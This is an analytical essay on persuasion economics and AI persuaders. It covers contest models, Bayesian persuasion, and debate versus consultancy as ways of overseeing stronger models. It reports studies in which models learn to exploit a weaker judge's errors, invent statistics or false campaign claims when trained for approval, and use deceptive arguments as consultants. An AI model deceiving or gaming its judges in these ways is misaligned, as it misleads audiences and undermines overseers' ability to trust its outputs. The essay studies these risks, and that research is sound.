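In the model, a face-value audience doesn't change its mind when both sides find nothing, even though a failure to find evidence can be informative. Suppose a well-funded side would find good evidence 60% of the time if it were right and 20% of the time if it were wrong. For a poorly funded side, the figures are 6% and 2%. Finding evidence triples the odds that either side is right, but finding nothing counts more heavily against the well-funded side. An undecided audience that understood the search would lower its belief in the well-funded side from 50% to 33%, because that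 side is half as likely to find nothing if it is right (40%) as if it is wrong (80%). If the poorly funded side found nothing, the audience would lower its belief in that side only to 49%.

Selecting evidence raises the same difficulty. If a side reads 12 documents of no real significance and presents the most favourable, that document will look stronger than a typical one by chance alone. An audience that knows about the other 11 will discount it, but a face-value audience will treat it as if it were the only one the side had read.

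The ratio form extends to audiences that make some allowance for this. Suppose neither side has the truth in its favour, costs are again 0.1 and 1, and a discounting audience divides each side's evidence by the effort behind it.

| Audience | Side 1's chance of winning | Each side spends |
|---|---|---|
| Takes evidence at face value | 0.91 | 0.083$V$ |
| Sees each side's effort and discounts half of it, on a logarithmic scale | 0.76 | 0.091$V$ |
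| Sees each side's effort and discounts it fully | 0.50 | 0 |
| Can't see effort, but knows the costs and discounts the effort it expects | 0.50 | 0.25$V$ |

If the audience sees each side's effort and discounts it fully, neither side has any reason to spend. If one side did have the truth in its favour, dividing out the effort would leave only that advantage, though somebody would still have to produce a little evidence.

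In the last row, the audience is not fooled, yet the two sides spend three times as much as they would in front of a gullible one. Neither side can stop spending, because the audience would still discount the evidence for the effort it expected and would mistake the missing evidence for a weak case. The even odds also bring side 2 back into the contest. Knowing that campaigns spin their evidence therefore protects an audience's judgement but does not reduce the campaigns' spending. Doing both requires the audience to know what each side actually spent.

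Real audiences probably fall between the first two rows. Skaperdas and colleagues cite field and experimental studies in which people didn't allow for the sender's strategy, and a model by Eyster and Rabin in which people allow for it too little. The AI experiments fit this fairly well. Chen's chatbot was no less persuasive when it introduced itself as an AI, though disclosing that is different from disclosing who paid for it. Liu's quiz takers, however, grew warier of Claude after it had argued for answers they were confident were wrong.

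That suggests the face-value assumption suits a single message from an unfamiliar source better than a long relationship. A voter may meet a campaign's chatbot once, but an official hears from the same lobbyists for years and has many chances to learn whose evidence is reliable. Skaperdas and Vaidya nevertheless apply the assumption to lobbying, and suggest that officials' failure to discount a richer side's advantage could be a major way that money buys favourable policy. If experienced officials do discount it, lobbying may still be expensive, as in the last row of the table, but the richer side would gain much less from it.

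## What changes when the persuader has no fixed budget

In the contest models, each side stops arguing when one more unit of effort costs more than it adds to the chance of winning. A language model can write another paragraph for a fraction of a penny, which moves that stopping point. The limits below show how far it moves as the marginal costs in the previous section's equations shrink towards zero. They are calculated from those equations, not taken from the contest papers.

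### Costs that shrink to nothing

This example uses the ratio form with $s = 1$ and a prize worth 100. Side 2 always pays 1 per message, while side 1's cost per message falls.

| Side 1's cost per message | Side 1's messages | Side 2's messages | Each side spends | Side 1's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 83 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 99% |
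| 0.001 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

Side 1's chance of winning approaches certainty, but the number of messages it sends levels off at $V/c_2$, which is 100 here. By then side 2 sends almost none, so sending more would barely improve side 1's chance. The audience receives at most twice as many messages as in the even contest.

The number of messages rises sharply only when both sides' costs fall. If each side pays $c$ per message, each sends $V/4c$ messages. When $c$ falls from 1 to 0.01, the audience receives 5,000 messages instead of 50, but each campaign spends the same total and has the same chance of winning as before.

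How much a cost advantage raises a side's chance of winning depends on $s$, the sensitivity of the outcome to effort. The two sides still spend equal amounts, so side 1's chance of winning is $c_2^s/(c_1^s + c_2^s)$. The last column below uses the value of $s$ implied by the earlier rough estimate from AI conversations.

| Side 2's cost as a multiple of side 1's | $s = 1$ | $s = 0.4$ | $s = 0.14$ |
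|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 72% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 94% | 72% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 99.6% | 87% |

The difference form can cap side 1's chance. With evidence of potency $\alpha = 0.5$, a side's chance can't exceed 75%, even if searching costs nothing.

In the ratio form, making messages cheaper for everyone doesn't help a poor campaign. Suppose both sides pay the same per message, but side 2 has only 4 to spend on a prize worth 100. Side 1's best reply is to spend 16, and side 2 then wins 20% of the time whatever a message costs. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap and widely available persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. In this model, that would happen only if extra messages stopped being useful at some point.

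### A reader with limited time

They stop being useful when the audience stops reading. Suppose the audience reads at most $K$ messages from each side. With equal costs, both sides fill their allotment once

$$c \le \frac{V}{4K}.$$

If $K$ is 50 and the prize is 100, that happens at a cost of 0.5. The poor campaign, with a budget of 4, can fill its allotment once the cost per message falls to 0.08, and its chance of winning then rises from 20% to 50%.

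Once both sides fill their allotments, cost advantages no longer matter, and the odds depend only on the truth and the audience's biases. If side 2 is right and its evidence is twice as strong, side 1 wins one time in three. Without the reading limit, a tenfold cost advantage would have given side 1 an 83% chance of winning with the same false claim. With the limit, side 1 would still have even odds if the audience were prejudiced enough to count its evidence double.

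This protection requires a separate allotment for each side, as in a court or a timed debate. In an inbox or a social media feed, all sides share one allotment. If people open 50 messages at random from a pile, side 1's share of what they read will on average equal its share of the pile, so sending more messages works as well as it did before.

The comparison of AI with human experts gives a rough idea of how near the reading limit is. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the unrestricted AI, which made about 37 claims per conversation, was 4.2 percentage points more persuasive than the restricted one, which made 12. That is about 2.6 points for each doubling of the number of claims. It is a rough upper estimate of the effect of the extra claims, because the messages also differed in length and speed.

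The unrestricted AI wrote about 294 words per reply over 6.5 turns, for a total of about 1,900 words, or 50 per claim. At 250 words a minute, reading them takes nearly 8 of the conversation's 14 minutes. Someone who read for all 14 minutes could get through about 68 claims, which would add a little over 2 points. Adding 10 points would take about 540 claims, or nearly two hours of reading.

The 2.6 points can't be a general law, however. Coaching raised the elite debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, so the coached debaters must have made only about 4.6. If each claim had added as much persuasion as it did for the AI, they would have been 3.6 points less persuasive than the restricted AI, which made 12 claims, but the two tied. Either a debater's claims persuade more than an AI's, or debaters make up the difference in some other way.

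Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why more claims persuade more. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular reader, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the second explanation is right, a persuader who already knew which argument suited which reader could use far fewer claims. If the third is right, invented claims would work as well as true ones. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims (an R² of 0.75 against 0.89), which fits the third explanation but doesn't establish it.

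### Rival elites with cheaper persuasion

A contest formula covers a single decision, but *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a series of decisions, with whoever governs able to shift public opinion before each one. The model uses a general cost function instead of a contest success function, and the opposition cannot persuade anyone until it takes office.

In each period, events determine which of two policies an elite wants, and the elite needs the support of at least half the public to get it. Getting that policy is worth $H$ to the elite, and moving a share $x$ of the public costs $c(x)$, which rises more than proportionally with $x$. The elite will therefore move at most a share $\Delta$ of the public, where $c(\Delta) = H$. If $H = 1$ and $c(x) = kx^2$, then $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 10 percentage points when $k$ is 100 and about 32 when $k$ is 10.

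A single elite that stays in power never moves opinion away from an even split and often moves it towards one. If 80% of the public support a policy that the elite might want to drop next year, dropping it would require winning over 30% of the public. When support is near 50%, the elite can win a majority for either side at little cost. Kunievsky proves that the elite takes larger steps towards an even split when persuasion is cheaper.

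Two opposed elites that alternate in power have a reason to avoid an even split, because the next government could turn an evenly split public just as easily. The elite in office may prefer what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock", a majority just large enough that its rival won't pay to overturn it. In the two-period version of his model this majority is ½ + $\Delta$, which grows as persuasion gets cheaper. It is 60% of the public when the cost parameter $k$ is 100 and 82% when $k$ is 10, and with $k$ below 4 even unanimous support would not be safe. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, opinion stayed where it was over large ranges when costs were high, and both elites moved it to an even split when costs were low.

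The semi-lock works only where opinion already leans one way. Moving the public there from an even split would cost the elite exactly $H$, more than it could expect to gain in the next period.

In this model, "polarisation" means only that the public divides evenly over a policy, so an ordinary close election would count as maximally polarised even if the two halves felt no hostility towards each other. The single elite wants this division because it doesn't know what it will want next. A party with fixed aims wouldn't need to keep its options open and would presumably just build the largest majority it could afford.

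### Effort fixed in training

A campaign manager decides whether the next broadcast is worth its price, but a language model makes no such calculation when it writes a reply. Its weights are fixed by then, and it produces one word after another until the reply ends, however important the subject. The operator still chooses how many conversations to start and, with best-of-k selection, how many drafts to pay for, but the developer has already determined during training how much effort goes into each message.

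For reinforcement learning, developers usually write the trade-off as

$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, such as the predicted change in a reader's attitude, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $\kappa$ is the price per nat of moving away from it. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\kappa}}{Z},$$

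where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the second equation for $r$ and put it into the first. The objective becomes $\kappa \log Z - \kappa D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Training therefore multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the starting model invents a statistic in 1% of its replies, and these replies move readers 5 points further than honest ones. If $\kappa$ is 2 points per nat, the trained model invents a statistic 11% of the time. At 1 point per nat the figure is 60%, and at half a point it is 99.6%. The penalty would treat an equally rare and persuasive honest argument the same way, because it depends on how unusual a reply is, not on whether it is true.

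The coefficient $\kappa$ closely resembles a marginal cost. If rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the trained model gains $\sigma^2/\kappa$ in average reward and moves $\sigma^2/2\kappa^2$ nats from the starting model. At that point, reward rises by $\kappa$ per additional nat, just as a campaign's last broadcast is worth what it cost. Halving $\kappa$ doubles the gain and quadruples the distance. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, the model gives only the highest-scoring reply that the starting model could have produced.

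But $\kappa$ is a setting the developer chooses, not a real expense, and it can be very small. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a small Llama model to persuade with a penalty coefficient of 0.001. If their training reward used the same seven-point scale as their tests, moving by one nat reduced the model's reward by only a thousandth of a point. The learning rate and the length of training probably limited how far the model moved more than the penalty did.

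A trained persuader also doesn't automatically send fewer messages when its opponent gains an advantage. In the table at the start of this section, side 2 cuts its output from 25 messages to 8.3 when side 1's cost falls to 0.1. If side 2 were an automated system that its operator left running at 25, side 1's best reply would be 133 messages, and side 2 would win 16% of the time instead of 9%. Whether the higher win rate is worth it depends on what the operator pays for those 25 messages, but the operator has to notice the change and decide whether to cut output, because the system won't adjust by itself.

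### What limits persuasion instead of money

Training is a one-off cost, so it adds less to the price of each conversation as the number of conversations grows. That cost can also be small. Cheng and You used about 2,700 training examples, with a language model as the audience instead of paying people to be persuaded during training.

Feedback from people costs more. The reward model that Hackenburg's team built in 2025 was trained on 56,283 conversations of about nine minutes each. Paying people for that time at the £12 an hour that the 2026 participants earned would cost about £100,000. That is a lot for a local campaign, but a national campaign that held a million conversations would spend only 10p more on each. The earlier estimates of the cost per voter show that getting each person to talk costs far more than that.

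Data can also be scarce because its owners won't share it. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the comparison with experts, doesn't allow its researchers to share most of the transcripts. Hackenburg and colleagues say this is because the transcripts often contain personal data, and because records of how far each conversation persuaded someone could help others train persuasive models.

A persuader also has to reach people. Platforms control access to their users with log-ins and identity checks, which Hackenburg and colleagues expect to become stricter as AI improves. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* criticises most research for concentrating on the effect per person, and Hackenburg and colleagues add that exposure usually varies far more than persuasiveness. A campaign that can write unlimited messages may therefore gain more from a bigger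 audience than from a better persuader.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade (2026)* predicts that most people will still read little political news even when AI is widely used, and that lasting changes in opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale. It predicts larger effects on the production of political content, where AI helps groups that previously lacked the means, and in countries where the state controls how developers build AI. These are forecasts from an essay, but they are consistent with the low reply rates of the 2026 text campaigns.

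Free repetition might overcome fading effects. In the follow-up after five to ten months, the AI's effect had mostly gone, but it was still 1.5 points larger than the humans', which had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4. A campaign could afford to have an AI repeat the conversation every month, but few could afford to have canvassers do the same. Hackenburg and colleagues list it as an open question whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and people would have to agree to have them.

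The remaining limit is the model's supplier, which can decide what positions the model will argue for. If two campaigns rent the same model and the supplier refuses one of them, the refusal works like a sharp rise in that campaign's marginal cost. Hackenburg's team point out that influence could then pass to the supplier even if every customer had equal access. A campaign that is refused can train an open model, but it may get a weaker persuader. Cheng and You's trained model moved its simulated audience by 0.38 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4o and 1.27 for DeepSeek-R1, neither of which they had trained for the task.

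### Free persuasion of a judge who understands it

The contest models assume an audience that takes evidence at face value. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the audience instead knows the persuader's aim and method and applies Bayes' rule without error. Persuasion uses no resources in this model, but there is still a firm limit on what it can achieve.

In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance of guilt, and convicts if that probability reaches at least 50%. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but must by law report the results fully and honestly. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict only the guilty 30% if the investigation were perfect.

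The prosecutor can do better with a flawed investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. Half of these 60 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts them all. She knows that 30 of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce this result. But she can't tell which 30, and acquitting all 60 would be no more accurate.

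The limit comes from a condition that Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility, which requires the judge's beliefs after the report to average out to her belief before it:

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3.$$

If the prosecutor's report raises the judge's belief in guilt in some cases, it must lower it in others. If she starts with a belief of $\mu_0$ and convicts at $t$ or above, the prosecutor can win at most a share $\mu_0/t$ of cases. A judge who starts at 30% and requires 90% certainty would convict at most a third of defendants.

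Adding a cost hardly changes this. *Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2013) charges the persuader in proportion to how much uncertainty the investigation is expected to remove, and shows that the same method of solution works. Suppose removing each nat of uncertainty costs the prosecutor as much as a conviction is worth. The best investigation then leads to conviction 57% of the time, compared with 60% when investigation is free, which is the most the judge's prior belief allows.

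The prosecutor's honesty matters much more. Suppose he can secretly repeat the flawed investigation and report only the result he likes. With five attempts, 94% of innocent defendants get at least one report that points to guilt. A judge who doesn't suspect this convicts 96% of all defendants, up from 60% with a single investigation, and the rate approaches 100% as the attempts increase. A judge who suspects it gives such a report a 31% chance of being right, barely above her starting belief, and acquits everybody. If repeats are free and unlimited, only an investigation that never points to an innocent person can persuade her, and the conviction rate falls from 60% to 30%.

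Real audiences are often unsure whether a source is honest. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models this with a report that is official with some probability and otherwise contains whatever the persuader likes. In the prosecutor example, as long as the chance of an official report is at least four in seven (57%), he can keep the conviction rate at 60% by making the official investigation more accurate. Below that, the conviction rate drops to zero, because even a perfectly accurate official investigation can't make the judge trust the report enough to convict.

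### Language models in the prosecutor's place

A chatbot doesn't commit to an investigation in advance. It chooses its words after it has seen the facts and the listener's last message. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion (2025)* handles this by writing the commitment into the game in ordinary language and having language models search for good strategies. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse (2025)* argues that open conversations have no such commitment, so it has the persuader explain during the conversation how its information works. For example, a prosecutor might tell the judge how often a test is wrong before giving its result. But a listener who can't check the explanation has to take it on trust, so it isn't a commitment in Kamenica and Gentzkow's sense.

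Cheng and You built the largest of these tests, using 475 claims drawn from online debates and an earlier Anthropic study. One language model argued for a claim over three rounds. Another, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, played the listener and chose one of seven stances, from strong opposition to strong support. Stronger models persuaded more, and most of their gains came from the use of several rounds. DeepSeek-R1 moved the listener by 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds.

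Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama against the same Llama listener raised its three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38 with either of two reinforcement learning algorithms. The gain also rose with listeners not used in training, from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 with Mistral and from 0.80 to 0.87 with Qwen. The choice of listener affected the gain more than training did, since the untrained model's gain with Mistral was more than three times the trained model's gain with Llama.

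The size of these shifts also suggests that the listeners weren't behaving like the judge. If the seven stances cover roughly equal ranges of belief, Bayes plausibility allows an average gain of at most one point, because the persuader can gain only by moving beliefs just past the next threshold. DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 points with Llama and 1.81 with Mistral. Uneven thresholds could allow more, but the simpler explanation is that the models believed one-sided arguments too readily. Forty-five people who reviewed 149 of the conversations found the listener's changes of mind broadly reasonable, but they may have judged each step without considering what the persuader left out.

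Computing the best way to persuade people is harder when they also talk to each other. Hoefer, Koglin and Tel (2025), in *Persuading Agents in Opinion Formation Games*, show that for many aims, including maximum polarisation, the best plan is to reveal everything or nothing. But if the persuader wants certain people's opinions to end up in specific ranges, finding even a roughly optimal plan can be computationally intractable.

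### How to weigh evidence that has become cheap

Bayes' rule gives a direct answer to how far an audience should discount cheap evidence. Take the earlier example, in which one search finds good evidence 60% of the time for a true claim and 20% of the time for a false one. After $n$ searches, of which the audience sees only a success, the likelihood ratio is

$$L_n = \frac{1 - 0.4^n}{1 - 0.8^n}.$$

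The likelihood ratio for a piece of favourable evidence is 3 if the persuader searches once, 1.47 if it searches five times and 1.01 if it searches twenty times. An audience that used to triple its odds on seeing such evidence should hardly react to it once searching is free, but should react if the evidence is missing.

The discount applies to how the evidence was selected and how much of it there is. It applies much less to evidence that would be hard to produce for a false claim, however large the persuader's budget. Examples are a prediction recorded before the event, or a test whose full results the persuader promised beforehand to publish.

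Making false reports costly can also help. In Nguyen and Tan (2019), *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Messages*, the persuader privately sees the result of an investigation, then pays a cost to send a report, and that cost depends on the result. Under certain conditions, the persuader reveals everything. Penalties for misreporting can create such a cost, and they don't shrink when writing becomes cheaper.

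People in the AI experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and they did not discount in this way. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. In Chen's experiment, disclosing that the writer was an AI made no difference. Readers can't learn from such a disclosure how many drafts or facts the writer discarded, and the discount depends on that number.

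An audience that discounts all easily produced arguments as worthless keeps whatever belief it started with, and if that belief is wrong, an honest campaign can't correct it with argument alone. In the example above, the campaign would need evidence of a kind that twenty free searches could not have turned up for the other side.

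## When AI persuaders compete for the same audience

Someone who hears only one side can't tell what that side has left out. A rival has a reason to point out the omissions, which is why courts hear both parties. Whether rivalry protects an audience depends on what the rivals can say and what the audience can check.

### Rivals who can hide facts but not fake them

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies parties who may withhold information but can't lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they report. Suppose there are ten relevant findings about the tram line in the earlier example, seven in favour and three against. One campaign reports its seven and the other reports its three, so the voter learns all ten without having to think about either side's motives. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the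 general result: if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known, all of it comes out in equilibrium.

Milgrom and Roberts say that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition between persuaders. For example, a voter who knew that there were ten findings and heard one campaign report seven in favour would infer that the other three were against. An unsophisticated decision-maker does need competition, but it may not be enough unless the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed. If the same construction firm funded both campaigns, neither would mention its record of late projects.

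The result fails if the voter can't check the findings. The campaign against the line can then invent four more, so that the voter counts seven on each side. Its rival can say these four are false, but the voter can't check that either, and the first campaign can say the same of its rival's true findings. Once both sides invent findings freely, the count is uninformative, and a sceptical voter would do best to ignore it.

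### Rivals who choose what to test

Competition can also fail when nobody lies. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two companies that each sell a drug with a 20% chance of working well for any customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can either say nothing or let every customer find out whether its drug would work well for them. The table gives the share of all customers who buy from company 1 and company 2, in that order.

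| | Company 2 says nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 says nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

When the two companies compete, each sells more by saying nothing, whatever the other does, so customers learn nothing. If the companies colluded, both would reveal information and sell to 68% of customers between them instead of 50%.

The outcome changes if each company can also test its rival's drug, because each would gain by exposing the other's failures. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version of this. Suppose that, whatever the others do, each persuader can alone produce any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. Then, in equilibria where nobody randomises, competition never leaves the audience with less information than collusion would.

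Political campaigns partly meet this condition, since they can search a rival's public record but not its private files. However, the proof also assumes that everyone sees the results and that no persuader can crowd out the others' messages. A chatbot that talks to a voter in private violates the first assumption, because a rival can't answer claims it doesn't see. Persuaders who can generate text at little cost can violate the second by producing far more than a voter will read. If the ten findings are mixed with 90 true but trivial statements and the voter reads ten items at random, they will see one finding on average.

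### Debate before a judge

AI researchers have tested competition between models as a way to supervise those that know more than their supervisors. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. Researchers hope that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

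*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. Both formats had the same limit on total words, so the debate judges didn't do better just by reading more. When debate judges chose the wrong answer, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

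Khan's team also made the models more persuasive, mainly by best-of-k selection, in which a model standing in for the judge picked from k drafts without seeing the story. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The judges in this part of the study were language models, so the results don't show that the same would happen with people.

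### Why optimisation helped in debate

With a consultant who is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is

$$\frac{1 + h - f}{2},$$

where $h$ is the share of right answers that the judge accepts and $f$ is the false positive rate. Selection for persuasiveness can raise both. Khan and colleagues suggest that models already argue well for right answers, which leaves $h$ little room to rise, while a consultant with a wrong answer can gain a lot by exploring deceptive arguments. If $h$ went from 0.85 to 0.90 and $f$ from 0.35 to 0.60, for example, accuracy would fall from 75% to 65%. Wen's raters were in a similar position, with nobody to point out the invented statistics.

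A debate judge compares two arguments, so the judge's accuracy depends on the difference in their persuasiveness. Khan's team gave each model one rating for arguing right answers and another for arguing wrong ones. The gap between these ratings determines the judge's accuracy, using the same kind of formula as Chatbot Arena. If a more confident tone adds 100 points to both ratings, accuracy stays the same. In the earlier notation, the persuasive surplus $Z$ is on both sides and cancels. In Khan's experiments, the gap widened with selection because the debaters improved more at arguing for right answers than for wrong ones.

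Genuine quotations probably explain much of this, since the story contains more support for the right answer. Judges became less accurate when the team removed quotations and left only arguments, and they were much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

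### Mixed results on other tasks

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison between debate and consultancy to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, using only language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but they consider consultancy easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

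The harder test compares debate with letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate improved accuracy for all but the weakest judge, though giving the judge the article worked better still. On text questions with no hidden article, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge.

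Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen, which is closer to how people use an assistant. On the text questions without an article, the model chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges tended to believe a single adviser whether it was right or wrong. When the adviser had an opponent, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

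The better format therefore depends on how the verdicts will be used. A judge who accepted everything this model said would be right 84% of the time, and a debate might be less accurate. But training the model on those verdicts would reward it for every mistake it argued for.

### Human judges with beliefs of their own

Khan's judges had no prior opinion about the stories, but the 68 judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) already had views on COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. They judged claims such as whether surgical masks block more than homemade ones, with advice from copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged. Among sceptics, accuracy after debate was only 4.7 points higher than after a single adviser,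 a difference that could be due to chance.

Combining the groups that Rahman and colleagues report, people with a single adviser were right about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. When a wrong adviser contradicted someone who had started with the right answer, it led them to abandon that answer about half the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model in a newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific subjects, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Each person judged one subject and had no software to verify quotations.

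| Experiment | Support for the arguments | Without help | After debate | After a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Citations of reference sources | 61–63% | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | No verified quotations | 41–51% | 58% | 49% |

Final accuracy was highest where judges had verified evidence, as the theory would suggest. But the experiments also used different questions, models and judges, and Carro's participants gained more from debate than Rahman's did.

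Carro's gain, from 41.3% to 57.6%, is weaker evidence than it looks. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, and some of the gain may come from people who guessed wrong at first and then guessed again. With about 90 people in the group, the final figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing.

Combining several people's verdicts seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, 65.3% of the groups' decisions were right. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added no benefit.

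The language models that judged the same subjects responded very differently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who wants to automate the judge would therefore have to test each model separately.

### Training models to debate

These experiments had existing models debate without training them to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors when it trained alone. When a critic argued against it, the judge stayed accurate throughout training and the model solved more problems correctly.

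This is more direct evidence than Khan's that an opponent can counteract the harm from optimising for approval. But the critic can learn to exploit the judge too, so the researchers stress that developers have to constrain both players. Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a critic can point to a specific wrong step that the judge may be able to check.

### Training models to win votes

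In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters each), to compete for simulated voters, shoppers and social media users. For elections, a model wrote two campaign statements from a real candidate's biography. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 voters with different personalities, who each chose a statement and explained why. The model learned to imitate the majority's choice and, in a second version, to predict the voters' comments as well. GPT-4o checked the results for false claims.

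The table gives the results of the second version. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Messages with false claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
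| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. The paper's summary pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation that came from Qwen, which makes the trade-off in elections look neater than it was. In absolute terms, disinformation rose by at most about 1.5 percentage points for either model, or roughly 15 more false statements among 1,024 candidates.

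The simulated audience also affected the result. El and Zou repeated the training with voters described by age, sex, education and income instead of by biography. The models gained more votes than before, but the average change in election disinformation was zero. Populist rhetoric, such as attacks on the "radical progressive left", increased with both audiences.

El and Zou tested only the sales messages on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product description in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. That is close to the simulated result, but it doesn't show how people would react to the election statements. Real voters might recognise a false claim from what they already know, and El and Zou accept that this could reduce the problem. The simulated voters had little information beyond the two statements.

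Both statements in the experiment promoted the same candidate, and no opponent replied to either. The "vote share" is therefore the share of simulated voters who preferred one statement to the other. This makes the training more like optimising a single adviser than like debate, so the experiment can't show whether a real opponent would have discouraged the false claims.

### Voters who hear both sides

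None of the voter experiments described so far gave the same person an AI persuader on each side of a question. Lin's participants talked to a model that supported one candidate, and Hackenburg and colleagues had people talk to one persuader at a time. Rahman's study comes closest, because its participants had strong views on a divisive subject and heard AI argue both sides. But they judged factual claims with known answers and could choose only true or false.

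The simplest prediction from one-sided experiments is that two equally persuasive AIs on opposite sides would cancel out. If each alone would move voters by 10 percentage points, hearing both would leave the average unchanged. The average could stay the same because the arguments balanced, or because each person accepted whatever suited their existing view and became more extreme. Alternatively, the better-supported side might win, as it tended to do in Khan's debates.

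An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by randomly assigning people to hear one side, the other, both or neither. With the same leftover standard deviation of 20 points as before, detecting a 2-point departure from simple addition would take about 3,100 people in each of the four groups, or about 12,500 in all, far fewer than the 77,000 in the largest study above. The researchers would also need to ask factual questions, since people could learn a lot even if the average opinion didn't change. They could also vary whether each persuader saw what the other had said, to test how much of the protection comes from being able to reply.

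### Unequal persuaders

Persuasive surplus cancels in a debate only if the two sides are about equally skilled. Suppose being right is worth 200 rating points, which gives the judge 76% accuracy when the same model argues both sides. If the model arguing for the wrong answer is 300 points stronger than its opponent, accuracy falls to 36%.

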